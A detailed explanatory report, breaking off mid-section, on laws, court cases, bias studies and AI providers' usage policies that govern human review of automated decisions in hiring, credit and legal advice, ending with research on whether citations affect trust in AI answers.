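Suppose the furniture company's owner had to write the sales manager's appraisal a year before she thought of dismissing him. She had three notes: "Q2 sales down", "forecast late twice" and "spoke to Dana re tone, warehouse". She gave them to a language model, which wrote:

> He has struggled to meet deadlines, and his tone has caused friction with warehouse staff. Despite coaching, his results have declined.

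The sales ledger confirms that sales fell in the second quarter. Emails show that the manager sent ten of his twelve monthly forecasts on time and that one of the late ones was waiting for figures from the accountant, so "struggled to meet deadlines" describes his record poorly. The note about tone omits whose tone it was. Dana, who runs the warehouse, remembers that the manager had complained about how a driver spoke to him, so the model reversed the complaint. Nobody coached him; the model added that detail, perhaps because appraisals that mention a problem often mention coaching too.

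If the owner was already annoyed with the manager, the paragraph may even seem like a better version of what she meant. To find the errors, she has to check the ledger and emails, speak to Dana, and ask the manager for his version of events.

If the owner signs the appraisal unchecked, it goes into the manager's personnel file. A year later, her lawyer uploads the file to a research tool, which produces a memo stating that the manager "has performed poorly". If the lawyer checks the memo against the file, the two will agree, even though a model wrote both statements and neither is based on anything anyone saw. The lawyer would be more likely to notice this if the owner had kept her three notes in the file and marked the paragraph as an AI draft.

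### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

Since the 1990s, European law has limited decisions made by software alone. The current limit is Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which in 2018 replaced a similar provision in a 1995 directive. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The regulation's preamble lists online recruitment without any human intervention as an example of such a decision. An organisation may still automate such a decision if a contract with the person makes it necessary, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. If it relies on the contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

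The word "solely" left a gap, because one company can produce a score and another can make the decision. The EU's Court of Justice dealt with this in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. A bank had refused somebody a loan after SCHUFA supplied a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and the bank made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant would have no way to get the score explained, since the bank couldn't explain it and SCHUFA wouldn't have to.

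The same reasoning could apply to hiring. If a supplier scores every applicant out of 100 and the recruiter never opens an application below 60, the recruiter formally rejects an applicant who scored 41, but the score has already determined the outcome. But the court was ruling on credit, and it didn't say how much weight a decision must give a score to draw strongly on it. The ruling probably doesn't cover a recruiter who reads every application and glances at the score afterwards, and many recruiters work somewhere between these two practices.

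The European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. *The Digital Omnibus*, by EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups, reports that an early compromise draft among the member states left that change out.

### The Amsterdam drivers

Article 22 can still apply to a decision when a person is involved in the process. Four Uber drivers challenged the company's decision to close their accounts for alleged fraud, and judges in Amsterdam considered what the person has to do for Article 22 not to apply.

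Uber's software used dozens of rules to flag suspicious trips, and two members of a risk team had to agree before the company closed an account. In 2021 the district court accepted this as human intervention, according to *March 2021*, WageIndicator's summary of the ruling. On paper, requiring two people to agree was a stronger safeguard than most employers have.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal overturned that finding for three of the drivers in April 2023. Fountain Court Chambers (2023), whose barrister Jacob Turner advised the drivers' lawyer, quotes the court's view that the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act". Uber hadn't explained how its employees had influenced the outcome, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the three drivers or let them respond. The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed him before closing his account,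 which made real human involvement plausible, according to *Uber judgment*, a commentary by the law firm BDK Advokati.

Uber had to prove what its reviewers did and failed, so the ruling doesn't prove that the risk team did nothing. WageIndicator's *April 2023* adds that the court had no examples or figures for cases in which the team had spoken to a blocked driver and based its decision on the conversation. A reviewer's note such as "GPS shows the road was closed, so the detour was justified" would therefore be better evidence for an employer than a second signature.

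The court also rejected Uber's argument that trade secrets allowed it to withhold everything about how it had reached the decisions. Six months later a court found that Uber still hadn't complied and ordered it to pay a €584,000 penalty, according to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties*, a statement from the drivers' union ADCU.

A much larger penalty followed in August 2026, when the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000. *Automated decisions* (2026), by CNIL, the French regulator that received the original complaint, reports that the authority found no human intervention when Uber deactivated drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings. The deactivations for suspected fraud were temporary suspensions. Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports that Uber will appeal. The company denies that it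 automated permanent deactivations and says it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021.

Pay raises the same issue. According to ADCU's *Gig economy workers score historic digital rights victory against Uber*, an earlier Amsterdam ruling treated the ride company Ola's deductions from drivers' earnings as automated decisions. A new collective claim, set out in Rechtspraak's *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc*, challenges how Uber's software sets drivers' pay and allocates rides. The claimants argue that drivers can't tell which data Uber uses or how it affects their income. A wrong payment for one ride may be too small for anyone to contest, even if the same error recurs thousands of times.

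### Britain's change of approach

Britain kept Article 22 after leaving the EU, but later replaced it with the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a move from a general prohibition with exceptions to a more permissive system based on safeguards. The change took effect on February 5, 2026 and doesn't apply to earlier decisions.

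A British employer can now let software reject applicants without first showing that a contract, a law or consent allows it. But the employer must tell applicants about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. Those limits could apply if a tool read about the sales manager's medical leave and then selected him for redundancy.

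Under the new wording, a decision is solely automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement". The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but anyone applying the test must consider how far profiling determined the result, and ministers can settle particular cases by regulation. Employers have an incentive to involve a recruiter just enough to count as meaningful, because they then don't owe rejected applicants the new safeguards. An applicant whom software rejects outright therefore has more specific rights than one whom a recruiter rejects after a quick look at the same ranking.

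### The EU AI Act's oversight duties

The EU's AI Act regulates the system as well as the decision. It classes software for recruiting, evaluating, promoting and dismissing people as high-risk, along with software that monitors workers or allocates tasks according to their behaviour or traits. *Employment*, an official European Commission guide, lists tools that match and rank candidates, and also background checks that give applicants a risk score.

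Adding a human reviewer does not by itself take an employer's software out of the high-risk category, according to *Employment Spotlight*, the law firm McCann FitzGerald's account of the Commission's draft guidelines. Human involvement matters only as evidence that the software does something minor, such as a narrow procedural task. The draft also covers freelancers, and American companies that assess candidates based in the EU, according to Faegre Drinker's *Draft Commission Guidelines on High-Risk AI*.

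The Act divides the duties between the company that supplies the system and the employer that uses it. Under Article 14, the supplier must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Under Article 26, the employer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also tell workers and their representatives before it uses such a system at work, and tell applicants that they are subject to one. These provisions remain in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended law.

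Neither article requires anyone to read each rejection. The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in a crowd, where two competent people generally have to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. For a hiring tool that rejects 5,000 people, the Act requires oversight in proportion to the risk, which might mean one trained employee who reads samples and can switch the tool off.

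The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duties for employment systems from August 2026 to December 2, 2027. For systems already on the market or in use by then, the duties apply only if somebody significantly changes the design afterwards, though public authorities must make theirs comply by August 2030. A private company could therefore buy a ranking tool in November 2027, leave its design unchanged and stay outside the oversight rules for years. Article 22 of the GDPR would still apply to decisions the company makes with the tool.

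### American state and city rules

No American federal law requires human review of automated hiring decisions in general. Federal discrimination law covers employers whatever tools they use, and a few states and cities have added their own rules.

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, relies on an audit. An independent auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex, race and ethnicity, or gives them above-average scores, and divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate. If a tool selects 200 of 1,000 men and 150 of 1,000 women, the ratio for women is 0.15/0.20, or 0.75. Under a long-standing federal rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 suggests discrimination, but the city sets no pass mark. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates at least ten business days before it uses the tool. The law does not require anyone to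 check whether the tool scored a particular person correctly.

The law covers only tools that carry more weight than any other factor, replace human judgement or overrule it, so many employers can decide that theirs is exempt. Enforcement has also been weak. The New York State Comptroller's *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025) reports that the responsible city agency reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations.

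California has two sets of rules on automated employment decisions. Its civil rights regulations, in force since October 2025, confirm that employers can be liable for discrimination by automated systems and require them to keep related records for four years. They don't mandate bias testing, but a court can consider whether an employer did any. The state's privacy regulations add duties for businesses large enough to fall under its consumer privacy law. From January 2027, such a business must give notice before it uses technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decisions about hiring, pay or dismissal. It must also offer an opt-out or, in many cases, an appeal to a qualified person who can overturn the decision. It need not offer an opt-out from hiring tools if it uses them only to assess ability to do the job and they work without unlawful discrimination.

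These privacy rules have one of the clearest definitions of human involvement among these laws. The reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision. A recruiter who sees only a ranking would fail the second condition.

Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect. It also requires them to tell workers and applicants when AI is used in employment decisions. An older Illinois law requires employers to give applicants notice and an explanation, and to get their consent, before using software to analyse their video interviews.

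Colorado has repeatedly changed its AI law. The 2024 version was due to take effect in February 2026, but legislators delayed it until June 30. Scace (2026), in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, reports that a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement on April 27. On May 14 the governor signed a replacement, Senate Bill 26-189. According to Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law*, the new law focuses on notice, record-keeping and human review, and covers decisions from January 1, 2027. It no longer requires impact assessments (Goodwin, *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act*, 2026). The state's attorney general must adopt rules on the disclosures by January 1, 2027.

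| Rule | Notice | Audit | Human review or appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Yes, before use | Yes, within the year before use | No |
| California, civil rights regulations | No | No, but testing can count as evidence | No |
| California, privacy regulations (from January 2027) | Yes, before use | No, but the business must assess risks itself | Opt-out or appeal, with exceptions |
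| Illinois, Human Rights Act | Yes | No | No |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 (from January 2027) | Yes | No | Yes |

In New York City, and under California's privacy regulations, an employer can avoid the main duties by giving a person a large enough part in the decision. That is reasonable if the person really decides, but if the review is only symbolic, the applicant loses the audit or the appeal without gaining a real human decision. Colorado's law is harder to avoid because, as Ogletree Deakins explains, it applies to technology that an employer uses to "materially influence" a decision. A ranking can materially influence even a recruiter who has the final say.

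### Mobley v. Workday and the case against Eightfold

The most important American lawsuit about applicant screening is against a software supplier, Workday. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40, applied for more than 100 jobs through its recruitment software without success. He alleges that Workday's AI tools discriminate by race, age and disability, which the company denies. JCA's *Hiring Discrimination Lawsuit Claiming Ageism* reports that some of the rejections came within minutes or hours, including overnight. Mobley cites the timing as evidence that no person had read his applications.

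In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin, of the federal court in northern California, let the age claim proceed as a preliminary collective action, which other applicants aged 40 and over can join. Workday wanted the court to treat the applicants separately, partly because employers use its recommendations in different ways. According to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, Lin answered that the central issue was whether the system had a disparate impact, meaning that it disadvantaged older applicants even if nobody intended it to. Evidence common to all the applicants could settle this, however much weight particular employers gave the recommendations. So having human recruiters at the end of the process didn't prevent a collective claim about the software, at least at this stage.

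Workday then argued that the federal age discrimination law lets employees, but not job applicants, bring disparate-impact claims. Two federal appeals courts elsewhere had already ruled this way, according to HR Dive, but Lin disagreed. Miller (2026) reports in *Workday must face nationwide discrimination claims over AI tools* that in June 2026 Lin also let claims under California law go ahead for applicants nationwide, because the alleged misconduct took place at Workday's California headquarters.

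On July 6 Lin refused to let Workday take the dispute over the age law to the Ninth Circuit before the case ends, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. These rulings let Mobley and the others keep trying to prove that the tools discriminate, but don't decide whether they do. Private cases have become more important because President Trump ordered federal agencies in April 2025 to stop using disparate impact to enforce civil rights laws.

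A second case, filed in California in January 2026, concerns accuracy as well as fairness. Two job seekers, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, sued Eightfold, whose software scores applicants from 0 to 5 on how well they match a job. They argue that these scores are consumer reports under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a 1970 law that also covers background checks. If a court agrees, an employer would have to give applicants a copy of the report before using it to reject them, and applicants could dispute mistakes. Eightfold denies wrongdoing.

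This would give an applicant an unusual chance to correct an error before it loses them the job. Suppose the software misreads "managed a team of 12" as "member of a team of 12" and lowers the score from 4 to 2.5. Under the current process, the applicant would probably never find out, and the recruiter would have no reason to check.

### Audits of models that screen candidates

Researchers usually audit these tools by giving a model the same CV under different names. Any consistent difference in the results must come from the name, since nothing else has changed.

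In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (2024), Wilson and Caliskan tested three models that convert text into numbers so that software can match CVs to job descriptions. They used more than 500 CVs and more than 500 job descriptions from nine occupations. The models significantly favoured names associated with white people in 85.1% of the tests and names associated with women in 11.1%. Each test was a statistical comparison between groups, so the 85.1% figure doesn't mean that 85% of Black applicants lost out.

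Later tests of chatbots found a different pattern. For *Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions* (2025), Rozado asked 22 models to choose between two CVs, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, for jobs in 70 professions. Rozado gave each pair to the model twice, swapping the names the second time. Across 30,800 choices, the models picked the woman 56.9% of the time. They picked the candidate listed first in the prompt 63.5% of the time, a larger effect unrelated to either person.

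A simple test can miss these biases. Karvonen and Marks, in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), added realistic details to a hiring prompt, such as a description of the company and an instruction to accept only the best candidates. Models that had looked fair with a plainer prompt now favoured Black and female candidates, with differences of up to 12% in interview recommendation rates. Instructions to avoid bias didn't reliably help. An employer that tests a supplier's model with a generic prompt may therefore learn little about how it behaves with the prompts its recruiters use.

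Bias can enter before candidates are ranked, through AI-written summaries of their CVs. In *Who Does the Giant Number Pile Like Best* (2025), Seshadri and Goldfarb-Tarrant compared summaries of otherwise identical CVs. About 10% of the summaries differed meaningfully when they changed the race associated with the name, and about 1% when they changed the gender. A recruiter who reads only the summaries would attribute these differences to the candidates.

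Models may also favour their own writing. Xu, Li and Jiang, in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025), simulated hiring in 24 occupations and estimated that applicants were 23% to 60% more likely to reach the shortlist if they had written their CV with the same model the employer used. A candidate could gain this advantage without being better at the job.

The studies used models from 2024 and 2025, and their results don't agree on which groups benefit, so an employer can't use them to predict what a current product will do. An employer can still use their methods to test its own system, by swapping names, reversing the order of candidates and comparing the results. It would need about 400 independent choices to have an 80% chance of detecting a preference as strong as the 56.9% Rozado found.

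This limits what a person reviewing individual cases can achieve. If a model slightly prefers one group, each of its choices may look defensible, and the pattern is visible only in the totals. Recruiters may also adopt the model's preference, and a later section covers experiments on this. But an audit of totals wouldn't find the misread team of 12. Most of these studies measured whether a model treats groups alike, and a model could pass while making false statements about every group equally often.

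### Appeals and review beforehand

An employer with limited time has to choose between checking decisions before they take effect and hearing appeals afterwards. One advantage of appeals is that they can take less time. Suppose 2,000 people apply for a job and the software rejects 1,900 of them. A recruiter who spent ten minutes on each rejection would need about 317 hours, or eight working weeks. If 3% of the rejected applicants appealed and each appeal took half an hour, the recruiter would need less than 30 hours.

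Appeals can also bring in facts missing from the file, such as the sales manager's medical leave or his lack of coaching. The only Uber decision to survive a challenge under Article 22 concerned a driver whom the company had interviewed. But this is an argument for hearing the person, which an employer can do before dismissing them.

People have to know they have something to appeal. Suppose 5% of the 1,900 rejections, or 95, are wrong. If the people wrongly rejected appeal no more often than the others, only about three of them will get a second look. Reviewers who checked every rejection and caught one mistake in five would find 19. These figures are invented, but they show that the argument depends on whether applicants with a good case are much more likely to recognise it than applicants without one.

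There is reason to doubt that they are. An applicant typically gets a short message saying that the company has chosen other candidates, without the summary, the score or any information about who got the job. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from BEUC, a federation of European consumer groups, makes the same point about automated decisions in general, that people can't challenge a decision without knowing why it was made. Mobley had to infer from the time of his rejection emails that software was involved.

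European law gives people some rights to an explanation. In a 2025 case about an Austrian woman whom a phone company had refused a contract because of her credit score, the EU's Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an understandable explanation of how the system had used her data, and that a formula would not be enough. *Article 86* of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation for people affected by high-risk systems, under which an employer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right covers decisions in which a person took part, so it applies to cases that Article 22 of the GDPR does not cover.

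AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, points out that the AI Act's right to an explanation, in Article 86, applies only where the GDPR doesn't already provide that right. The 2026 amendments postpone the rules that make a hiring tool high-risk, so applicants probably can't use the right before December 2027, even though the amendments don't postpone Article 86 by name. Applicants will also have to ask for the explanation, and the employer may have filled the job by the time it replies.

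Appeals therefore suit dismissals better than hiring. A dismissed worker usually knows the events, can name witnesses and has a strong reason to fight, though even the Uber drivers needed years and a union's support. A rejected applicant has few of these advantages. For hiring, an employer could have a recruiter read a random sample of the rejected applications in full, without seeing the scores, and compare the recruiter's decisions with the original ones. If the recruiter would have interviewed five of a sample of 100, the employer would have reason to look again at the other 1,800 applications, including those from people who never thought of complaining.

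## What AI providers require of their customers

Businesses that use Claude or ChatGPT accept the provider's usage policy, and the largest providers' policies now call for human involvement in many decisions about jobs, credit and legal rights. An employer may therefore have agreed to have a person review its rejections, even in a state with no law on AI in hiring. These policies are contract terms, so a rejected applicant usually can't sue over a breach, but the provider can cut off the employer's access.

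### Anthropic's two duties

Anthropic's current Usage Policy took effect on November 12, 2026. It sets two duties for any "High-risk AI Recommendation", a term that covers advice to individuals and decisions about them in 11 areas. Four of these areas matter most for legal, financial and personnel work.

| Area | What counts as a High-risk AI Recommendation |
|---|---|
| Legal | Advising an individual on their rights or liability, or on what to do in a specific legal matter; preparing legal documents for them to sign or file |
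| Finance | A personalised recommendation to buy, sell or hold specific investments; advice on an individual's own taxes; preparing their tax return |
| Credit | Approving or refusing a loan, setting its amount or rate, or producing a credit score for such decisions |
| Employment | Screening, ranking or rejecting candidates; hiring and promotion; setting pay or hours; evaluating, disciplining or dismissing a worker |

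The first duty is human review. A qualified person with authority to change the recommendation must "meaningfully review" it before it reaches an individual who might rely on it or before anyone uses it to implement a decision. The policy requires a licence only where the law does and accepts experience in place of training, so a recruiter can review a rejection. An assistant who can only forward the rejection doesn't qualify, because they have no authority to change it. Neither the policy nor Britain's new data law defines what makes a review meaningful.

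Second, the business must clearly tell the person who receives the advice, or who is the subject of the decision, that AI helped to produce it. The disclosure doesn't have to name Claude or Anthropic.

The memo about dismissing the sales manager reads like legal advice, but the legal area covers advice to individuals, and the client is a company. The memo also evaluates a worker, so it falls in the employment area if the owner uses it to decide whether to dismiss him. She would then have to tell him that AI was used. The lawyer is qualified to review the law on bonuses but knows little about how the manager did his job, so the owner would also need to review the memo.

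### What the policy leaves out

The duties don't cover work that only supports a recommendation. Claude can explain how notice pay works, because general information isn't advice on a person's own circumstances. It can do internal drafting, research and summarising. It can carry out a decision that a person has already made, or apply a rule that leaves no room for judgement. If a delivery job requires a driving licence, Claude can turn down every applicant who ticked "no licence" without a recruiter reading the forms, but it can't turn down applicants who seem unreliable in the same way, because that takes judgement.

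Some harmful errors fall within these exclusions. If a conventional scoring model refused the car loan and Claude only wrote the letter that wrongly blamed "unstable employment", Anthropic's policy doesn't appear to require anyone to review the letter, though lending law still requires accurate reasons. CV summaries are harder to classify. A summary that a recruiter reads before making their own decision looks like internal summarising, but it can influence that decision as much as a ranking does.

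Anthropic also waives the review for some decisions that are wholly favourable to the individual. The waiver covers paying an insurance claim, approving coverage for care a clinician has ordered, granting access to a health service, and granting or continuing a public benefit. An insurer could let Claude approve a $3,000 claim in full, but a person would have to review an offer of $2,400 for the same claim, because a reduced amount isn't wholly favourable.

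Hiring and credit are not on that list. The policy gives no reason, but there are plausible ones. If the furniture company has one vacancy and Claude picks one of 40 applicants, Claude has also turned down the other 39. A loan comes with a rate and a repayment schedule, and an approval with conditions doesn't count as wholly favourable. Unlike a paid insurance claim, a loan also leaves a debt, which the borrower may be unable to repay even if they got exactly the loan they asked for.

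### OpenAI, Google and Microsoft

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, prohibit customers from automating "high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review". These actions include decisions, transactions and submissions that materially affect a person's rights, safety or other important interests, in areas such as employment, credit, law and medicine. Customers may not build or offer tools that give others tailored advice requiring a licence unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. They also may not suggest that the AI holds a licence.

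OpenAI leaves more to the customer's judgement than Anthropic does. OpenAI's rule on high-stakes actions doesn't require the reviewer to have any training or any authority to change the result, and its policy imposes no general duty on customers to tell the affected person about the AI.

In November 2025 OpenAI's *Usage policies* still referred to high-stakes "decisions". The later change to "actions" matters for AI agents. Suppose an agent fills in and files the furniture company owner's tax return. Under the old wording, a software company could argue that the owner had decided to file and the agent had only done the paperwork. The new wording explicitly includes submissions, so a person has to review the return.

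Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* bars customers from making automated decisions "without human supervision" if they materially harm people's rights in areas such as employment, finance and law. The clause does not cover advice. It applies only to harmful decisions, so an employer could automate interview invitations more easily than rejections. "Supervision" may require less than "review", since a person can supervise a system without reading each output. In 2025, Microsoft's code of conduct for its business AI services similarly required appropriate human oversight of decisions with serious consequences for a person's legal position, finances or job opportunities.

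### How the rules changed

Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) banned businesses from automating decisions about individuals' creditworthiness, employment or housing. It also required a qualified professional to review legal, medical or financial advice before consumers received it. In June 2024 Anthropic dropped the ban and listed loan approvals and CV screening as high-risk uses, which it allowed if a professional reviewed the results. The change is smaller than it looks, because the 2023 ban applied to automated decisions and arguably didn't cover those that a professional really reviewed.

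The next revision left it unclear whether the high-risk requirements covered dealings between businesses. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025), published that August, announced that the requirements applied when a model's outputs were "consumer-facing, and not for business to business interactions". But the clause that took effect in September, as quoted in ConductAtlas' *High-Risk Use Case Operator Safeguard Requirements*, covered decisions "directly affecting individuals or consumers". If a supplier had built a CV-ranking tool on Claude and sold it to the furniture company, the supplier could have argued that the requirements did not apply, because only the recruiter saw the ranking. The applicants could have argued that they did, because the ranking directly affected them.

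The 2026 text favours the applicants because it no longer limits the high-risk requirements to consumer-facing uses and explicitly lists the ranking of candidates. The requirements apply when the output advises or decides about an individual, regardless of who reads it first. They don't cover purely commercial work, such as comparing two timber suppliers. The policy binds both the supplier and the employer but, unlike the EU's AI Act, doesn't divide the responsibilities between them, so their contract should specify who arranges the review.

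Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of the changes as clarifications, and Cornelißen's *Claudes neue Usage Policy* (2026) reports the company's position that the high-risk duties are unchanged. The duties themselves are the same, but a supplier that relied on the August 2025 announcement now has obligations it could reasonably have thought it didn't have. The list of areas also grew from seven broad categories to 11 and lost automated journalism, according to Rijo's *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (2026).

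From October 29, 2025, OpenAI's policy barred people from using its products to give "tailored advice that requires a license", for example on law or medicine, unless a licensed professional was appropriately involved. Kang (2025), in *OpenAI Sets Policy Against Legal, Medical Advice*, reported this as a bar on any such advice, and some lawyers celebrated, overlooking the exception for professional involvement. ChatGPT continued to draft contracts on request, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* (2025), and Karan Singhal, who led OpenAI's health AI team, said that the model's behaviour hadn't changed.

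The 2026 wording makes that mistake harder to make, because it applies to people who build or offer tools that advise others, and a tenant who asks ChatGPT about her own lease is doing neither.

### Four cases

The two policies often lead to the same result, but they get there by different tests.

| Case | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| A lawyer's internal research memo | No review until the lawyer passes it on as advice to an individual | Allowed |
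| A chatbot that drafts a will for a consumer | A qualified person must review the will first, and the consumer must know about the AI | A licensed professional must be involved if the advice requires a licence |
| Software that rejects CVs automatically | A qualified person must review the rejection first, and the applicant must know about the AI | A person must review it |
| A personalised fund recommendation | A qualified person must review it first, and the customer must know about the AI | A licensed professional must be involved if the advice requires a licence |

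Professional and court rules require the lawyer to open the decisions cited in an internal memo, but neither policy does. A lawyer who copied a fake case into a brief could comply with OpenAI's terms and still face a fine.

In England and Wales, people can write wills for others without a licence, so a will-writing company there might fall outside OpenAI's clause on licensed advice. Anthropic's policy would still require someone with the right training or experience to read the will. If a chatbot drafts a will that leaves a woman's house to her brother and suggests that he witness it, he could lose the house, because English law generally cancels a gift to a witness. A trained reviewer would quickly catch the mistake, but without one it might go unnoticed until after her death.

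For CVs, Anthropic's policy is more demanding than the AI Act. It requires review of each recommendation that the employer acts on, while the Act may require only that a trained employee monitor the system. Reviewing 1,900 rejections at ten minutes each would take eight weeks, which is the work the employer bought the software to avoid. The employer could approve all 1,900 with one click, but that would be hard to describe as meaningful review. OpenAI requires human review but does not state how thorough it must be. It separately bans evaluating people by their "social behavior" or "personal traits", so a tool that scored applicants for friendliness might break its policy even if a recruiter read every score.

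A provider's contract can require more human review than the law does, as with fund recommendations. American regulators allow automated advisers to recommend investments without a person reading each recommendation, but a firm that let Claude choose the funds would still need a reviewer under the contract. The firm could avoid this requirement by having a fixed formula choose the funds and using Claude only to explain the result, which would also make the choice easier to audit.

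### Who should carry the responsibility

In *OpenAI Tries to Shift Responsibility to Users*, Muldowney and Bender (2025) argue that OpenAI wants to avoid liability for bad legal and medical advice while still earning money from people who seek it. They agree that nobody should use a chatbot for such advice, but they hold the companies accountable because the companies design products that imitate the language of doctors and lawyers.

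Lawyers interviewed by Bloomberg Government also saw a transfer of liability, though they were less sure it would work. Brenda Leong of the law firm ZwillGen said OpenAI aimed to "overtly shift as much responsibility to the user" as possible. Anthony Davis, a legal ethics specialist, pointed out that a malpractice claim normally requires some agreement to give legal advice, and that OpenAI's terms help rule out such an agreement. Oliver Roberts of Holtzman Vogel thought OpenAI might countersue a user for breaching its terms, and expected people without lawyers to suffer most. The 2026 wording gives OpenAI less basis for such a countersuit, since a litigant who asks about his own case isn't offering a tool to others.

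Anthropic has also changed its wording on responsibility. Its 2023 and 2024 policies made "your business" responsible for the accuracy of what it gave people, while the 2026 policy makes "the qualified person" responsible. A contract between Anthropic and an employer doesn't by itself make a recruiter liable to an applicant, but the new wording assigns responsibility to the recruiter even if a manager allowed only ten minutes per CV.

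The providers have a reasonable case for involving professionals. Anthropic's *Updating our Usage Policy* explained the 2024 requirements by saying that some decisions have significant consequences for individuals and need specialised expertise. The provider also knows much less about the case than its customer does. The furniture company can tell that the March commission is missing from a pay record, but Anthropic can't. Baker Donelson's *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies* adds that the terms fit new state laws on professional oversight of AI, so customers in those states would need a reviewer anyway. Singhal defended letting the chatbot answer legal questions at all on the grounds that it helps people understand legal and health information. A blanket refusal would be hardest on people who can't afford a lawyer.

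These arguments are strongest when the customer is a law firm or a bank, which has somebody able to do the review, and much weaker when a person is using a chatbot alone. Neither policy requires a lawyer to review what the company's own app tells the public, and a tenant who could judge the answer about her lease probably wouldn't have needed to ask. The provider decides how readily its model produces a guess instead of declining to answer. Users can't change that, so it is hard to justify making them bear all the harm from the errors.

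### Enforcement

OpenAI used to check applications before they launched. According to the policy's changelog, it dropped the approval requirement for developers in October 2022 and the registration requirement two weeks later. It has since relied on monitoring, much as FINRA now proposes for brokers' communications. OpenAI can withdraw access or impose other penalties, and users can appeal.

Anthropic also monitors use, and can warn customers or limit, suspend or terminate their access. Rijo points out that the company can now act when it suspects a violation, whereas the previous version referred to learning of one. According to the help page for its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, Google uses both automated systems and human reviewers to look for misuse.

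A provider that monitors prompts can see a request for malware, but it can't see whether a person reviewed the output, because the review happens after the text has left the provider's system. A request to rank 2,000 CVs looks the same whether the recruiter will read all of them or none. To find out, the provider would have to ask the customer for records, such as how long reviewers spent and how often they changed the result.

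Complaints could fill part of the gap, and Anthropic invites people to report inaccurate or biased outputs. But an employer can follow the disclosure rule by telling a rejected applicant that it used AI, without naming the model, and the applicant then would not know which AI provider to complain to.

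## Whether citations change how far people rely on an answer

AI providers can't see whether a customer's reviewer read an output properly, but a product can attach citations so that a lawyer, for example, can more easily check a memo claim by claim. A citation prevents an error only if the lawyer opens the source and notices that it doesn't support the claim. If the lawyer never opens it, the citation may do harm by making the memo look more reliable than it is.

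Citations may raise people's trust in an answer or prompt them to check it, and checking may expose an error. Experiments have to separate these three effects, but most studies measure only one or two, which explains much of the apparent conflict between their results.

### Trust in answers with citations

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, tested 303 paid participants from Prolific, a recruitment site for online studies. Each participant asked ChatGPT ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer, which was up to three sentences long, from 1 to 10. The researchers randomly assigned people to see no citations, one or five. Some of those who saw citations got relevant web pages, and others got pages from earlier participants' questions. Each citation appeared as a number, and people had to hover over it to see the web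 address.

In one study, citations raised trust even when they were random, and one citation raised it as much as five. But the effect was small, since the published test statistic implies that the number of citations explained about 0.7% of the variation in ratings. The test also treated all 3,040 ratings as independent, although each person gave ten, so the result looks more certain than it is. The software found the relevant citations by searching Google after ChatGPT had finished writing, so even these weren't the sources of the answers.

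Participants hovered over a citation in only 193 (9.8%) of the 1,976 answers with citations, and they trusted those answers less. Participants chose whether to check, so their doubt may have led to the checking rather than the reverse. Ding and colleagues favour this explanation and treat checking as a sign of distrust. A difficult question could also make people both trust an answer less and check it.

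Another of their results suggests that checking does lower trust when the citation is bad. Participants rated answers with random citations lower than answers with relevant ones, though they could tell the difference only by hovering over the citations. Because chance determined which kind participants saw, earlier distrust can't easily explain the gap. Of those who saw citations, 42% checked at least once, so some may have found one irrelevant address and become suspicious of every later answer.

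When participants checked a random citation, their trust averaged 7.55, close to the 7.73 for answers with no citation. Random citations therefore seem to stop raising trust once people check them, but they don't seem to lower it below the level for uncited answers.

Li and Aral found a similar pattern in a larger experiment, *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), with a sample representative of the US population. They published their plan before collecting the data. Reference links raised trust in AI search results even when the links were wrong or invented. Both studies asked people how much they trusted an answer, so they don't show how many would have acted on a false one.

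### How often citations support their claims

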